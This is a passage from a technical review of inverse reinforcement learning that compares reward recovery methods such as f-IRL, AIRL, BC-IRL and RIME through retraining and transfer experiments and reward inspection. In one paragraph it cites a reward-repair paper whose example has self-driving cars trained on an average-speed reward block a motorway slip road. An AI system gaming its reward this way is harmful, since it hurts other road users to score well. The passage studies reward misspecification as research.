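| Jensen–Shannon | −log(1 + u) | −0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |

Only differences within a row matter, because adding a constant to the whole row doesn't change the covariance. Forward KL gives far more weight to a state the learner visits too rarely than to one it visits too often, while reverse KL weights the two equally on this scale.

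In the single decision, the forward KL version of f-IRL changes the two rewards by 0.3 in the first step, as maximum-entropy IRL does. The reverse KL version changes them by 0.35 and the Jensen–Shannon version by 0.15. Over longer runs, f-IRL differs more from maximum-entropy IRL, because the covariance links each state to the others on the same run. When the distributions match, u is 1 everywhere and every run has the same total score, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing.

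The reverse KL version has the advantage that a designer can write down a target distribution without normalizing it, because multiplying dᴱ by a constant only adds a constant to h_f. A designer without demonstrations could, for example, give low density to unsafe states.

### The training loop and its cost

f-IRL repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward and record its runs.
2. Estimate the ratio u(s). If someone has specified the expert's distribution, fit a density model to the learner's states and divide. If there are only demonstrations, train a discriminator D(s) and use D(s) / (1 − D(s)).
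3. Calculate the covariance over the recorded runs and move the reward's parameters one step against the gradient.

The discriminator only measures the ratio. A separate reward network accumulates the changes from all the rounds, so the reward remains usable after training ends.

The formula assumes that the policy in the first step is optimal for the current reward. Training one from scratch in every round would be very slow, so Ni and colleagues start from the previous round's networks, train for only 10 more episodes and reuse old data. They use soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. The loop can still take a lot of computation. In a test with a simulated two-joint arm and a specified target distribution, they sampled 30,000 states in each of 800 rounds, or 24 million in all, just to estimate the learner's density.

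The gradient is also weak at the start of training. If none of the learner's runs come near the expert's states, u is close to zero on all of them and barely distinguishes one run from another. So when demonstrations are available, Ni and colleagues compute the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert runs. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

In one experiment, Ni and colleagues reused a recovered reward for a different task in the same environment. A point had to cross a square room to a tiny region in the far corner, which gave a reward of 1, while two other corners gave 0.1. SAC on its own always ended up at one of the 0.1 corners. Ni and colleagues ran f-IRL with a uniform target distribution over the room, which produced a reward that rose with distance from the start. When they used that reward as the potential in a shaping term, SAC reached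 the far-corner region under many more settings.

### Newer ways around the loop

Several later methods shorten the loop. Maximum-Likelihood IRL, for example, alternates a reward update with one or a few policy improvements. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the loop entirely in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They first clone the expert with a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by refining random noise in small steps. To do so, it learns the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, which shows how to change an action slightly so that the expert would be more likely to choose it.

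For an entropy-regularised expert, α log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V does not depend on the action, the clone's gradient multiplied by α is the gradient of Q (if the entropy bonus favours no action in advance). Chen and colleagues use this in three stages:

1. They train a network for Q whose slope with respect to the action matches the clone's gradient. An extra term makes the expert's action score higher than slightly altered versions of it. They then estimate V from Q.
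2. The slopes leave an unknown number b(s) to add to Q and V in each state. They choose the b(s) that keeps the implied rewards small along recorded steps and makes Q zero once a run has ended.
3. They calculate Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step and fit a reward network to the results.

This procedure is a neural-network version of the formula for all the rewards that fit a noisy expert, and b(s) corresponds to the free choice of V. The second stage therefore relies on a convention, much like the penalty in IQ-Learn, although requiring that nothing counts after a run ends adds an assumption about the task. Leaving out b(s) made the results worse on every task where Chen and colleagues tested this.

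Chen and colleagues tested their method on six tasks, including mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen and a hand turning a pen. The correlation between recovered and true rewards averaged 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.66 for AIRL. In the mazes and the kitchen, they also trained a new SAC policy on each recovered reward, and their method's rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings. Recovering the kitchen reward took 1.87 hours, including training the diffusion policy, while the fastest other method took 3.33. The 1.87 hours don't include training a new policy on the reward. The method needs good coverage of the expert's behaviour, and its results declined when they halved and then quartered the demonstrations.

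Successor-feature matching, a 2025 method, avoids the loop by not learning a separate reward. A *successor feature* is the expected discounted total of a feature from a given point onwards, the same kind of total that Abbeel and Ng matched. The learner adjusts its policy directly to bring its totals closer to the expert's, so training produces no reward network that could be used elsewhere.

### Retraining in the original environment

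In a *retraining test*, researchers freeze a recovered reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and score that policy on the true reward. The new policy starts by acting roughly at random, so the recovered reward must guide it in states that the original learner may no longer visit. Researchers can't tell from the original learner's score whether the reward does this.

The test in the original environment is useful mainly for catching rewards that work only alongside the policy trained with them. Passing it does not show that the reward captures the expert's goal, because the log π reward, which only restates the expert's policy, would pass perfectly.

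Ni and colleagues ran it on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The algorithms received a single expert trajectory. The table gives scores as a fraction of the expert's return. The f-IRL scores are averages over its forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon versions.

| Method | Policy scored | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
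|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Trained alongside the reward | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Retrained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Trained alongside the reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Retrained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | Trained alongside the reward | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Retrained from scratch | Not tested | Not tested | −0.03 | Not tested |

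The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL clearly pass the retraining test. Retraining appears to improve the results on Ant, but the original scores come from three runs per method, which varied widely. In the original Ant runs, maximum-entropy IRL had a mean return of 3,179 and a standard deviation of 2,721.

The older method does about as well as f-IRL, so the covariance gradient can't be what makes a reward reusable. Both methods change the reward in response to a policy trained on it. Restricting the reward to depend only on state did little harm on HalfCheetah, although the true reward there includes an effort penalty that a state-only reward cannot represent exactly.

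The same experiments provide some evidence that IRL can help even when nobody needs the reward afterwards. From one demonstration, the reverse KL version of f-MAX, which matches distributions without keeping a reward, scored 0.94, 0.49, 0.71 and 0.60 on the four robots. It equalled f-IRL on Hopper and did worse on the other three. Behavioural cloning scored 0.00 on all four. However, f-MAX's lower scores may partly reflect how hard it is to tune, since Ni and colleagues found it extremely sensitive to its settings and needed different ones for HalfCheetah than for the other robots.

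### Why AIRL's scores disagree

AIRL's near-zero scores are surprising because Fu and colleagues had found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant and GAIL scored 1,359, compared with the expert's 1,538. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL scored 1,643, compared with the expert's 1,811.

Those figures are for a version of AIRL whose reward can depend on actions, whereas Ni and colleagues restricted the reward to states. Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored only 892 on HalfCheetah, about half the expert's return. But it scored 1,089 on Ant, so the restriction doesn't explain a score of zero. A shortage of demonstrations is also an unlikely cause, because AIRL's scores in Ni and colleagues' tests stayed the same with 1, 4 and 16 trajectories.

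Part of the HalfCheetah gap comes from the choice of expert. Ni and colleagues trained their expert with SAC, and it scored over 12,000, so AIRL's 0.19 corresponds to a return of about 2,370. That is higher than the return of Fu and colleagues' expert, if the two papers score the task in the same way.

Fu and colleagues trained AIRL with TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update. Ni and colleagues also replaced TRPO with SAC so that all methods would use the same optimiser. They could not get AIRL to work with SAC on any robot except HalfCheetah, even after extensive tuning.

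*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that AIRL can imitate well with SAC. Zhang and colleagues update the policy several times after each discriminator update, because the discriminator otherwise tends to overfit. On Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, this version came close to the expert and learned faster than AIRL with PPO, an optimiser similar to TRPO. But the researchers gave it up to a million recorded steps of expert behaviour, far more than Ni and colleagues' 1 to 16 trajectories, so their results don't show that it works with few demonstrations.

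For recovering a reward, they recommend the opposite choice, PPO. They learned rewards with either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on them in altered mazes and on simulated ants with altered legs. The rewards learned with PPO led to nearly the same performance as the true reward, as long as SAC trained the new policy, while those learned with SAC led to poor performance. Because the environments had changed, these tests don't show whether the SAC rewards would also have failed in the original ones.

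Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If SAC is the optimiser, the recovered reward contains, besides the true reward and shaping, the extra term

γα E[ log π(a′|s′) ]

This term depends on how random the policy is at the next step, which depends on the dynamics. However, the proof assumes that the expert maximises ordinary return while the learner also receives an entropy bonus. If both receive the same bonus, the extra term cancels. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between the models of the expert and the learner, which SAC need not cause.

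A second possible cause is that the entropy bonus is counted twice. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes one, and Zhang and colleagues run SAC on this reward, which adds its own. Even an exact match with the expert is then unstable, because the discriminator's reward is zero there and SAC's bonus pushes the policy to become more random.

They also propose a new condition for when AIRL recovers the true reward, to replace the requirement that all states are linked. The matrix P − I must have rank n − 1, where P contains the probabilities of moving between the n states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This condition isn't sufficient, because the earlier two-state environment in which actions have no effect satisfies it, yet the expert's behaviour there reveals nothing about a state-only reward.

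Zhang and colleagues report that, on the ant, the reward was still changing after 4 million steps and settled only after about 9 million. Rewards saved at six points during the next million steps all worked well for training new policies. Someone who intends to reuse the reward should therefore check that it has settled before stopping training, even if the learner already imitates well.

### A better first policy can leave a worse reward

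The most detailed study of retraining failures, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), used rewards learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour rather than from demonstrations. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. The learner repeatedly collected comparisons of its own behaviour, fitted a reward to them and trained its policy on that reward.

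On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's training from 1 million to 8 million total steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training raised the first policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies, so judging the rewards by the first policy would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

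They suspect that the comparisons were too similar. A policy that trains for longer between rounds soon behaves well, so most comparisons are between two good stretches of running. Few show how to get from flailing to running, which an untrained policy needs to learn. With less training between rounds, the comparisons covered a wider range of behaviour.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a simple grid task. On a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale, more training there moved the learned reward further from the true one, but the retrained policies did no worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial failure is unlikely in such a small task, because the first policy either finds the best behaviour or explores too little for the reward to be useful.

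The problem was clearer in a larger grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policies mostly stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outer room. These comparisons barely constrained the reward network's values for the outer room, and it sometimes gave a few outer cells higher rewards than any inner cell. Some retrained policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost nothing.

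Averaging five reward networks fixed this. The networks' errors in the outer room differed, so the average had lower peaks, and every retrained policy did at least as well as the first policy trained with the same reward. The first policies performed about the same with one network or five, so their scores did not show the benefit of averaging.

IRL could have the same weakness, since demonstrations from a good expert also cover few bad states. The retraining score of 1.02 on HalfCheetah shows that IRL doesn't always have it. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that f-IRL adjusts its reward from the first round, when the learner still behaves badly, and those early changes may carry over into the final reward.

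Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report better retraining results, again with a reward learned from simulated comparisons instead of demonstrations. Their method starts with a flawed reward written by a person. For example, a reward for high average speed on a motorway leads self-driving cars to block the slip road so nobody else can join. The method learns a correction to add to the written reward by comparing runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy. In three of the four tasks, the reference policy was a clone of recorded behaviour, but it was used only to provide runs for comparison.

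The training objective keeps the correction close to zero on runs that the original reward ranked correctly. When the ranking was wrong, the objective favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's. This leaves most of the original reward unchanged, including in situations that no comparison covers. That may help with retraining, because the reward an untrained policy receives then depends less on a neural network's extrapolation.

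Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that new policies trained reliably on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. When they trained policies for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and in one about pandemic restrictions, but eventually got worse in a task about insulin doses for diabetes. A reward that passes a retraining test of one length can therefore still fail a longer one.

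## Experiments in which the environment changes

The retraining test is more informative in a changed environment, where a reward that only restates the expert's policy is likely to fail. Most studies compare the retrained policy with the imitator's old policy, which gets no further training. This comparison is weak because only the learner with a reward trains in the new environment.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

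Fu and colleagues ran the best-known tests. They first took their small random environments of 16 states, drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each recovered reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while the policy trained on the reward that could depend on actions did only marginally better than acting at random.

Fu and colleagues then used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a target. During training a wall forces it to go round on the left, and for the test they moved the wall so that it had to go round on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" runs forwards. For the test, they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a very different gait.

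In both tasks, AIRL's reward was held fixed and a new policy was trained on it in the changed environment. GAIL's policy was trained in the original environment and used without retraining. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What was carried over | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
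| GAIL, policy without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, training on the state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true reward. The action-dependent reward encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. The policy trained on that reward was also trained in the new maze, yet it scored about the same as GAIL's frozen policy. Training in the new maze therefore does not by itself explain why the state-only reward succeeded.

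Transfer worked less well for the ant. The state-only reward was the only one that got it to move forwards at all, but the ant scored 41 percent of what it achieved with the true reward. It learned to turn and face forwards, then crawl on its hind legs, whereas the best policy for the intact ant was to run sideways. Fu and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. One possible cause is that the crawling ant takes up postures that the intact ant never did, so the reward network has to extrapolate.

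Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test and got 141.1 with f-IRL and 145.5 with maximum-entropy IRL. The older method again did as well as the newer one, and both scored less than half the benchmark of 315.5. Fu and colleagues report the same benchmark figure, but they trained their policy with TRPO, whereas Ni and colleagues used SAC. SAC might have scored more than 315.5 on the true reward, in which case the real gap is wider.

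Other entries in Ni and colleagues' comparison should also be read with care. They copied the AIRL and GAIL scores from Fu and colleagues, and could not reproduce the AIRL result. They list the score for GAIL's policy on the ant as −29.9, but in the original table that is the maze score, and the ant score is −58.8. They also report 232.5 for f-IRL, but this comes from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, while the figures for the other methods are unchanged.

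The shortfall may not be inherent in recovered rewards, since the best ones in Zhang and colleagues' altered-ant experiments nearly matched the true reward.

### New starting points and goals

Sometimes the task changes while the dynamics stay the same. For example, Ni and colleagues' reward helped an agent cross a room to a hard-to-find corner. They also tried the discriminators from GAIL and f-MAX for the same purpose, but these followed a different pattern that would not have spread an agent evenly over the room, which the target distribution required.

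*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether recovered rewards work from new starting points. The task was to move a point to the centre of a flat area, and four short demonstrations approached the centre along the arms of an X. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X and low everywhere else. AIRL's and f-IRL's rewards both passed the retraining test from the original starting points, where new policies trained on either reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.08 from the goal. From starting points that the demonstrations did not cover, the averages rose to 0.53 for AIRL and 1.04 for f-IRL, though the AIRL figure is very uncertain because each method had only three runs.

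The AIRL reward peaked close to the goal but was almost flat away from the demonstrated paths, so a new policy had little to guide it there. With 15 million training steps instead of 5 million, the distance fell to 0.08. The reward would therefore score much better under the theoretical definition of transfer, which assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the recovered reward, than it did in the shorter experiment.

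Szot and colleagues designed BC-IRL to give guidance over a wider area. It compares the learner's actions with the expert's, whereas maximum-entropy IRL compares where they go. BC-IRL updates the policy on the current reward, then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's on the demonstrations. It differentiates through the policy update to find the change in the reward that would have brought the actions closer. The policy explores well beyond the demonstrations during training, so the reward has to be useful there too. On the same task, BC-IRL's distance was 0.03 when the policy started from the original points and 0.04 when it started from the new ones.

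Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal that changed from run to run. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals were inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. The table gives the share of successful runs. "Reward" means they trained a new policy in the test setting using the recovered reward, and "policy" means they reused the old policy unchanged.

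| Side of the goal cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

At 0.40 metres, retraining on the recovered reward raised AIRL's success rate from 57 to 94 percent. At 0.55 metres, where the demonstrated cube makes up 5 percent of the volume, retraining on the same reward did slightly worse than keeping the old policy. A recovered reward can therefore be useful at a moderate distance from the demonstrations but useless further away. BC-IRL's reward remained useful further out than AIRL's, but it too was starting to fail.

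### Imitating under several dynamics at once

Training can also prepare an imitator for changes in the environment. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) sampled a few environments with different gravity or mass, recorded a separate expert in each, and trained one policy to act in all of them. Their method, RIME, does not recover a reward.

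A GAIL policy trained at a single level of gravity worked well only near that level, and for Hopper the range was very narrow.

RIME trains a discriminator Dᵢⱼ for every pairing of an environment i with an expert j, to distinguish the learner's behaviour in i from the demonstrations by j. With two environments there are four discriminators. While the learner acts in environment i, its temporary reward is

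minⱼ −log( 1 − Dᵢⱼ(s, a) )

The learner is thus scored at every step against the expert it resembles least. A close variant, which Chae and colleagues call OMME, picks that expert using averages over whole runs instead.

Chae and colleagues argue that matching occupancy measures is unreliable here, because pooling them over several environments could mean that occupancy measures and policies no longer correspond one to one. But they count equations and unknowns using only the pooled flow constraint, and each environment has its own. If the same policy is used in every environment, dividing the pooled occupancy measure by the pooled state distribution still gives that policy, π(a|s).

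The main difficulty is that the experts act differently in different environments. Suppose a task has one decision, and the expert always picks A in low gravity and B in high gravity. A learner that picks each half the time matches an equal mix of the demonstrations perfectly but is wrong half the time in both environments. No policy can do better in both unless it can sense or infer the gravity.

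In the main experiments, the experts demonstrated at 50 and 150 percent of normal gravity, or at 50, 100 and 150 percent. Chae and colleagues then tested each policy at 21 gravity levels from 50 to 150 percent. The table gives the average return over those levels, followed by the return at the worst level. "Pooled GAIL" uses a single discriminator for all the environments.

| Method | Hopper, two environments | Hopper, three | Walker2d, two | Walker2d, three |
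|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 3,164 / 2,316 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 5,197 / 4,821 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 2,879 / 2,261 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 5,107 / 4,485 |
| Pooled GAIL | 1,798 / 959 | 2,905 / 2,290 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 4,550 / 2,544 |
| Cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 799 / 448 | 971 / 313 | 792 / 595 |

RIME did best throughout, but adding a third environment helped pooled GAIL much more than it helped RIME. On Hopper, the third environment brought pooled GAIL's average within about 8 percent of RIME's, and its worst case almost level with RIME's. More varied demonstrations can make up for much of the difference between algorithms.

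RIME also worked when gravity and mass both varied, with experts only at the four combinations of extreme values. On Hopper its average return was 3,043, against 1,636 for pooled GAIL. All these averages cover conditions between the ones the experts demonstrated. RIME also needs an expert in each sampled environment, and the learner must practice there too. Chae and colleagues did not compare RIME with a recovered reward.

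### A test on a thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues made that comparison in small, randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained ten of these environments, all deterministic. After 100 demonstrations, they tested every method on 1,000 new environments with random outcomes and recorded each method's largest loss of return in any of them.

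The experiments varied how much the ten training environments differed. In a *uniformly diverse* set, every pair differs to about the same degree. In an *arbitrarily diverse* set, some environments resemble many of the others and some differ from most of them. The losses below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper, and lower is better.

| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
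|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no initial cycling | Chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active IRL, with initial cycling | Chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, cycling throughout | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
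| RIME | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Environment design, an earlier method by Buening and colleagues (2024), also chooses where the expert demonstrates. A value of 2.86 in the table means a loss of 0.0286 over a run of 100 steps. If the rewards were as large as the experiment allowed, a random policy would collect roughly 9 in reward per run. Most of these losses are therefore small, even in the worst of 1,000 environments.

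With demonstrations from one environment, cloning did better than IRL in both columns. This fits the theory, since several rewards can fit one expert and the wrong one can transfer worse than the expert's own policy. Seeing the expert in several environments helped. In the uniformly diverse sets, it cut IRL's loss from 18.18 to about 3, and RIME reached 4.91 without any reward.

RIME's task was also harder in one respect, because it had to use a single policy in all 1,000 environments, while the IRL methods trained a new policy for each one. That restriction may explain some of the gap between 4.91 and 2.86.

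The case for recovering a reward is stronger in the arbitrarily diverse sets, but it depends on which environments the demonstrations come from. Active IRL lost 12.63, about half as much as RIME. IRL that cycled through the environments lost 19.59, hardly less than the 20.01 lost by a clone of one expert. RIME did worse than that clone, perhaps because a policy scored against very different experts becomes a poor compromise between them.

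The uniform sets may have been less diverse than their label suggests. The search that built them targeted a second principal angle of 45 degrees between environments, but the paper reports an average of 0.03 radians, or about 2 degrees. The reported average for the arbitrarily diverse sets is about 33 degrees. Unless the 0.03 figure is a misprint, RIME's good result comes from environments that were nearly alike on the measure that matters most for recovering a reward from two experts.

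GAIL's scores do not measure how well a matched policy transfers. Villin and colleagues name only cloning and RIME as methods that deploy a single policy, and they group GAIL with the IRL methods. By that description, they trained a new policy on GAIL's discriminator in every test environment. GAIL's vanishing reward is not suited to this use. Cloning's scores of 15.05 and 20.01 are a better guide to what GAIL's own policy might have scored, because a policy that perfectly matches the expert in the training environment is the expert's policy there.

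Villin and colleagues also tested active IRL on sets of 100 small mazes, where the agent earned a reward for waiting at one of three goals. Without initial cycling, active IRL needed only 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of cycling throughout with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off all the goals. An expert in an open maze of this kind wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than any other. This test scored the learner on the same mazes from which it could request demonstrations, unlike the main test.

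These environments were small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy for each reward. A robot needs practice to learn each new policy, and practice on the real machine is expensive. In *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) used distribution matching to reduce the amount of practice needed on the real machine. They trained a program to alter the actions sent to a simulator until its transitions resembled those of the target environment, then trained the agent in the adjusted simulator on a known reward. In several tasks, this gave higher returns in the target environment than earlier methods of the same kind. Someone with a recovered reward could also adjust a simulator this way and then train the agent on that reward.

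### Matching again in the new environment

Hao and colleagues call IRL crucial for applying demonstrations from a test track to city streets. But if the demonstrations are still available, one could instead train a new policy to match them in the new environment. Fu and colleagues did not give the imitator this additional training in their comparison.

In the earlier two-state example, repeating the matching after the swap works perfectly if the learner matches transitions between states and ignores actions. The learner then acquires the same policy as an agent trained on the state-only reward. Both methods assume that the expert did not care about the actions themselves.

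If that assumption holds and the learner can reproduce the expert's state distribution, it earns the expert's original return without recovering the reward function.

Several experiments support matching the expert's states. In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) report that ordinary imitation methods performed worse when the learner's dynamics differed from the expert's, and that their state-matching method was particularly effective in this setting. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports similar robustness on HalfCheetah. Its method uses a Wasserstein distance, which penalizes the learner less for narrowly missing one of the expert's states than for missing it by a wide margin.

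*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) tests much larger changes to the body. The demonstrations came from a HalfCheetah with half its torso and an ant with two disabled legs, while the learner had only recordings of the standard bodies performing poorly. The learner reached the expert's level using a reward for similarity between whole stretches of movement. Methods that match occupancy measures directly either failed to converge or remained well below the expert.

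In this experiment an intact ant imitates a disabled one, the reverse of Fu and colleagues' setup. An intact ant may be able to reproduce most of a disabled ant's movements, but a disabled ant can't copy a gait that needs four working legs. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues report trying to match the intact ant's demonstrations again on the disabled one. Their results therefore show that a reward transfers better than a frozen policy, but not whether it transfers better than redoing the matching on the disabled ant.

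### When the expert's distribution is out of reach

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) describes a problem that arises when the expert can move from one state to another in a single step but no action available to the learner has that effect. The learner must then make a different transition, and its choice depends on how it measures the mismatch with the expert.

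A simplified maze illustrates the problem. Suppose the expert spends 20 percent of its time on a path to the left of the wall and 80 percent at the goal. In the new maze the left path is a dead end, but a path on the right reaches the goal in the same time the left path used to. The learner can either go right or enter the dead end and stay there.

- **Reverse KL** gives an infinite penalty for visiting any state the expert never visited. The learner never takes the right path, so it stands in the dead end in every run.
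- **Forward KL** gives an infinite penalty for never visiting a state the expert did visit. The best match takes the right path in four runs out of five and stays in the dead end in the fifth.
- **Jensen–Shannon**, the divergence that GAIL uses, leads to almost the same compromise as forward KL, with about 21 percent of runs in the dead end.

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would send the learner right every time. Minimizing any of the three divergences would not, because time spent on the left path is part of the behavior being matched. The learner cannot infer from the demonstrations alone that the path was only a means of reaching the goal.

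Researchers have tried to fix this by changing what the learner is trained to match. The 2022 paper on transition disparity trains an intermediate policy, called an advisor, in the learner's own environment. The advisor favours actions that lead close to the expert's next state, and the learner imitates the advisor. Burnwal and colleagues describe a related approach in which the learner matches a substitute state distribution while that substitute is moved towards the expert's. Other methods they cover discard demonstrations that the learner cannot reproduce. One trains a model to identify the action that would produce each recorded transition, or to indicate that no action would. Such a model can be hard to learn accurately.

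These repairs work if the feasible behaviour nearest to the expert's is also good. For a robot with slightly weaker motors, it probably is. In the maze, the nearest behaviour could be standing just behind the wall, close to the goal in a straight line but with no way through. To choose a better measure of distance, a designer has to know which departures from the expert matter, which is much of what a reward function would have specified.

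### When the expert's distribution is no longer worth reaching

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) argues that a demonstration helps only if the learner can follow it and if following it is a good way to do the task. New dynamics can change either condition, so a demonstration that the learner can still follow may no longer be a good one to follow.

Suppose an expert takes ten steps to go round a lake and then stays at its destination, where the reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.5. Then a bridge opens that cuts the journey to two steps. A learner that matches the old state distribution exactly still goes round the lake and earns 3.5, whereas crossing the bridge would earn 0.9²/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1. Neither better matching nor more demonstrations from before the bridge opened would close this gap.

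RIME has the same difficulty if none of its experts had a bridge in their environment. If one of them did, the learner would have an example of crossing it, but RIME would still score the learner against the experts who went around.

A recovered reward has the clearest advantage in this situation, provided it is accurate on the bridge. The expert never crossed the bridge, so the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about the value of being there. A state-only reward that is high at the destination and neutral elsewhere would send the learner across. A reward like the one AIRL learned in Szot and colleagues' navigation task, high along the demonstrated routes and low everywhere else, could keep the learner on the road around the lake.

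## Studies that inspect a recovered reward

The other main reason to recover a reward is to inspect it before training a policy on it. Someone who did so could notice that the reward was high only along the expert's old route, and correct it. Inspection only requires understanding the reward the policy will train on, whereas learning what the expert cares about requires the expert's true reward.

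### Why a reward might be easier to check than a policy

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that goals are often simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. In an example they borrow from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to grow more complex as machines become more capable, while human goals remain about as complex as they are now, so the advantage of reading the reward rather than the policy should increase.

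They also point out that people can check a reward before they deploy, or even train, a policy. If a policy behaves badly, examining the reward directly can show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed, which the policy's behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

The argument about simplicity applies to the goal itself, but a recovered reward may be much more complicated. For example, the log π reward restates the expert's policy, so it is as hard to read as the policy.

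### A reward for missing goals

Michaud and colleagues tested how much people can learn by inspecting reward networks. In their first environment, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal square, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network receives images from before and after each step. Computing the correct reward requires both, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it.

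A *saliency map*, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. They tested this on handmade images. The output was close to 1 when there was no goal, close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, and negative when there were many goals.

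They then trained new policies in a grid with goals in both corners. The network's outputs were wrong there, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one, and the policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object instead.

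For two Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one part of the screen at a time to see which parts affected the reward network's output. In Breakout, the network relied mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it relied mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a reward. Breakout's score display changes one step after the reward, too late to help the network predict it. The table gives the true return of policies trained on each reward.

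| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps did not predict which reward would train a better policy. The Breakout reward relied on a sensible feature but did no better than the Seaquest reward, even after the Seaquest network lost its main source of information.

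Michaud and colleagues fitted these networks to the true reward for each step of an expert's play rather than learning them through IRL. This should give a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone, so the errors suggest that IRL rewards may have similar problems. However, these results don't measure the errors in IRL rewards themselves.

### Equivalent rewards that look different

Saliency maps highlight the inputs that change the reward, whether or not they change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by ten greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may completely change the policy, even if the output changes only slightly. Potential shaping also makes these maps hard to interpret, because it can change the reward values without changing the best policy.

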